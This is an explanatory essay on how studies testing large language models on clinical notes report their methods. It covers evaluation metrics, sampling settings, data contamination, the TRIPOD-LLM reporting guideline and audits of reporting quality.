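*Testing and Evaluation of Generative Large Language Models* (Du, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) included only studies that ran generative models on original health record data and reported numerical results, which excluded tests on exam questions or synthetic patients. The review included 196 studies from a search on 9 November 2024, about a quarter of them in radiology.

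Clinical decision support, such as suggesting a diagnosis or treatment, was a task in 122 studies (62%). Only 11 studies covered summarising records, and 10 covered communicating with patients. GPT-4 and ChatGPT each appeared in more than half of the studies.

The reviewers seem to have interpreted "health record data" loosely. One of their examples, a study of glaucoma diagnosis, used case reports, according to its title. Doctors usually write case reports for journals, and they are tidier than the notes doctors write during a working day.

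Du and colleagues found 35 automatic scores, most of which compare a model's text with a reference text or with the source. These scores take little effort to compute, but are useful only if they agree with expert judgement. Three studies checked whether they do, and the table shows results from two of them. The figures are Spearman correlations, which are 1 when two measures rank the texts identically and 0 when the rankings are unrelated. The first column of results covers the concluding paragraphs that models wrote for PET scan reports.

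| Automatic score | Quality of PET conclusions | Correctness of clinical summaries |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU (shared word sequences) | 0.41 | 0.13 |
| ROUGE-L (longest shared sequence) | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| BERTScore (similarity of word vectors) | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| MEDCON (shared medical concepts) | – | 0.18 |
| BARTScore, adapted to PET reports | 0.57 | – |

Du and colleagues write in one place that none of the scores correlated with human ratings, and in another that none correlated strongly. The second statement matches the reported correlations. The correlations with correctness are especially low, probably because one word can reverse a sentence's meaning. For example, "No rash after ceftriaxone" shares three of its four words with "New rash after ceftriaxone".

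The review covers how researchers scored the models but does not count the models' mistakes by type. *Large language models in healthcare quality management* cites a review by Busch and colleagues that counts how many studies reported particular problems. Of its 89 studies across 29 specialties, 87.6% reported incomplete or incorrect output and 42.7% reported problems with reproducibility. These are shares of studies, so a study that found one wrong answer counts as much as one that found hundreds.

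*Operationalizing Large Language Models for Clinical Research Data Extraction* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) recommends reporting extraction errors separately for difficulties in the notes, such as negation, uncertainty, timing and abbreviations. Hospitals could then see whether a model's mistakes affect the facts they need.

### Details that change the result

The output of a prompted LLM depends on details that older studies did not have to report. A rule-based system gives the same output every time it processes a note, so its rules and dictionary describe it completely.

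A product name such as "GPT-4" does not identify a model precisely, because the company can update the model without changing the name. Readers need to know the exact version and when the researchers used it.

Readers also need the full prompt, since its wording can change which model scores higher. In Zhang and colleagues' test on clinic records, adding a role to the plainest prompt moved Qwen3-1.7b ahead of the larger Qwen3-8b. If the paper had tested only one of these prompts and omitted its wording, readers could not have known that the ranking depended on it.

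Sampling settings control how the model chooses each token. The most important is the temperature T, which changes the probability of token i as follows:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the score that the network gives the token. Suppose a model can choose among three answers for the status of ceftriaxone in the invented progress note, where the correct answer is "stopped":

| Temperature | "stopped" | "active" | "unknown" |
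|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.19 |

The model almost always outputs "stopped" when the temperature is near zero. Top-p limits the choice to the most likely tokens, and setting a random seed can make the draw repeatable.

Because answers can vary, a paper should state how many times the researchers ran each prompt and how they combined the results. Imagine 1,000 notes like this one, each processed five times at a temperature of 1. The model's score depends on the counting rule:

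| A note counts as correct if | Score |
|---|---|
| the first answer is right | 60% |
| at least three of the five answers are right | 68% |
| any of the five answers is right | 99% |

A trained classifier with 75% accuracy would score higher than the LLM under the first two rules and lower under the third. If the paper gave only the LLM's 99% and the classifier's 75%, a hospital might replace the classifier with a worse system.

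The reported consistency of LLM responses varies widely. *Applications of large language models in tumor boards* (2026), a review of LLMs that recommend cancer treatment, cites one study in which only 32% of ChatGPT's responses were fully consistent across repeated queries, and another in which all of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's responses were consistent. The studies differed in more than the model, so their results are not directly comparable.

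An LLM may also have been trained on the data used to test it. LLMs learn from public text, which may include published cases and their diagnoses. Suh, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies*, found 109 studies that tested LLMs on radiology cases. Of these, 71 used public data sets, and none reworded the cases. Private hospital notes are less likely to have been in the training data, and notes written after the model's training ended can't have been. Papers should therefore state when the notes were written and when the model's training ended.

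Studies that use people to judge free-text answers should describe how they chose the raters. *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Yang, Ko and Woo, 2026) reviewed 71 studies that used human raters. Panels generally had five members or fewer and most often consisted of clinicians from a single specialty. Forty-five of the studies concerned public health uses such as health information and patient education, so these findings apply more to chat than to clinical notes.

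### TRIPOD-LLM

General reporting guidelines did not cover most of these details. Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues (2025) extended the TRIPOD guidelines for prediction models to LLMs in *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models*. They drafted a list of items, surveyed experts about it and settled on 19 main items with 50 subitems. Thirty-two of the subitems apply to every study, and the other 18 apply only to certain study designs or tasks. The table shows the main items that matter most for clinical text.

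| Item | What authors should report | Related gap in older studies |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Sources, and dates of the oldest and newest text | Unclear sampling of notes |
| Analytical methods | Model version, last training date, sampling settings, cut-offs | Unstated cut-offs in medical coding |
| LLM output | Metrics, date of use for closed models, raters' qualifications and agreement | Ambiguous F1 scores |
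| Annotation | Guidelines, number and background of annotators, agreement | Number of annotators or their agreement missing |
| Prompting | How the prompt was designed and chosen, and on which data | None, since older systems had no prompts |
| Open science | Protocol, registration, availability of data and code | Little shared code or data |
| Participants | Numbers of patients or documents in each part of the study | Missing sizes of training and test sets |

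The guideline therefore covers much of what Davidson and colleagues looked for in radiology studies with their 15 criteria in 2021. It requires authors to discuss how well their results would generalise, but not to test this through external validation, which most of those studies lacked.

The modular design also has a gap. The subitem on sampling settings applies to three of the four types of study, but not to evaluations of a model in clinical use. Some of these evaluations will still have to report the settings, because a study can belong to more than one type.

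Gallifant and colleagues expected the checklist to go out of date quickly, so they publish it online as a "living document" and planned to have a panel consider changes every three months. Authors should therefore state which version they followed.

Other guidelines overlap with it. MI-CLEAR-LLM (September 2024) is a shorter checklist for accuracy studies, covering the model, randomness, prompts and the independence of the test data. Park and colleagues (2025) updated it. *Reporting checklist for foundation and large language models in medical research (REFINE)* (2026) is an international consensus guideline with a broader scope. CHART covers chatbots that give health advice, so it is less relevant to extracting information from clinical notes.

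### How far published studies comply

Suh and colleagues conducted the most detailed audit, applying items from TRIPOD-LLM and MI-CLEAR-LLM to 246 radiology studies published between 30 November 2022 and the end of 2024. They split the studies at 25 July 2024, when TRIPOD-LLM first appeared online.

| Detail reported | All 246 studies | Earlier 124 | Later 122 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact model version | 68 (28%) | 33 | 35 |
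| Date of use | 88 (36%) | 46 | 42 |
| Full prompt | 101 (41%) | 64 | 37 |
| Number of attempts | 56 (23%) | 34 | 22 |
| Sampling settings | 41 (17%) | 17 | 24 |

Elsewhere in the review, the number of studies that reported sampling settings is 34 instead of 41. Either figure is low.

Some of these studies tested models on images or exam-style cases, but 93 concerned radiology reports, a form of clinical text. Reporting was about as poor in those 93. Only 20 (22%) gave both the exact version and the date, 40 (43%) gave the full prompt, and 16 (17%) mentioned the sampling settings.

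The fall in the reporting of full prompts was the only change in these details that remained statistically significant after the reviewers corrected for multiple comparisons. Over the same period, the number of studies that gave only part of their prompts rose from 32 to 49. The audit does not establish the reasons for these changes. It is too early to judge the guideline's effect, because researchers probably wrote most of the later papers before it was available.

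Reviews of other uses of LLMs report mixed findings. *Applications of large language models in tumor boards* covers 31 studies, *Large Language Models for Chatbot Health Advice Studies* (2025) covers 137, and *Multiturn Large Language Model–Based Conversational Agents for Patients With Cancer and Caregivers* (2026) covers eight.

| Use | Studies | Full or sufficient prompt | Sampling settings or other model parameters |
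|---|---|---|---|
| Radiology reports | 93 | 43% | 17% |
| Tumour boards | 31 | 74% | 10% |
| Health advice from chatbots | 137 | 68% | – |
| Conversations with cancer patients | 8 | 0% | 25% |

The reviewers used different standards, so small differences between their figures mean little. For example, the tumour board figure of 10% counts only studies that fully reported the parameters, whereas the radiology audit counted any study that mentioned them. The share for chatbot advice may be high because a prompt for such a study can be a single question, while one for extracting facts from notes can run to several pages.

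Only one of the eight studies of conversations with cancer patients cited the TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline. *Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology* (2025) applied the guideline to 23 studies of kidney medicine and found that authors often left out prompting details and seldom shared code.

Shankar and colleagues assessed nine studies of breast cancer pathology reports against the TRIPOD+AI reporting guideline. They used it because they had registered their methods before its extension, TRIPOD-LLM, was available. All nine studies described which patients or reports they included, but only four provided code and two had registered a protocol. Six reported nothing about fairness, so readers can't tell whether the software worked equally well for different groups of patients.

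### Good reporting of bad studies

A paper can satisfy every item on a reporting checklist and still describe a poor test. Gallifant and colleagues say that TRIPOD-LLM is "not a quality appraisal tool". Authors can also satisfy some items easily without being open. They can meet the requirement to give details of code availability, for instance, by stating that their code is unavailable.

Full reporting still makes a poor design easier to detect. One pathology study described how its team had built the reference standard, so Shankar and colleagues could tell that GPT-4o had helped to produce the labels it was tested against. If the paper had mentioned only "expert-reviewed labels", GPT-4o's accuracy of 96.1% would have looked much more convincing.

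Reviewers need a separate tool to judge study design. Shankar and colleagues used PROBAST+AI, which assesses the risk of bias, and rated five of the nine studies as low risk throughout. They rated three as unclear and one as high risk because it had no formal separation between training and test data. Nine studies are too few to reveal much about the wider field, but the ratings show why reviewers need to assess design as well as reporting.

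### Notes that cannot leave the hospital

Hospitals usually cannot publish the notes on which they tested a model, so outsiders cannot repeat the test exactly, even with a complete checklist. But hospitals can usually share the code and the prompts, which are instructions and normally contain no patient information. Few-shot prompts are an exception if they include examples from real notes. Researchers can replace these with invented examples, but should then rerun the test, because the new examples may change the score.

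Another hospital can then run both on its own notes and publish only the scores, which also provides external validation. The tests are comparable only if the two hospitals use the same model. Each hospital can store and run an open model itself, as Martin and colleagues did with several in Calgary's secure computing environment. If a company withdraws a commercial model, nobody outside the company can repeat the test.

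Chen, He and colleagues describe how a hospital could keep its results repeatable. For every run, software would record the versions of the model, prompt and output format, the sampling settings, and any corrections by staff. Before adopting a new version, the hospital would compare its results with the old version's on a retained set of notes, and it could return to the old version if the new results were worse. An auditor with access to the hospital's systems could then repeat an analysis without removing any notes from them.

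Outsiders still could not inspect the notes to check the labels. They would have to rely on the paper's account of who labelled them, what instructions the annotators followed and how often they disagreed.
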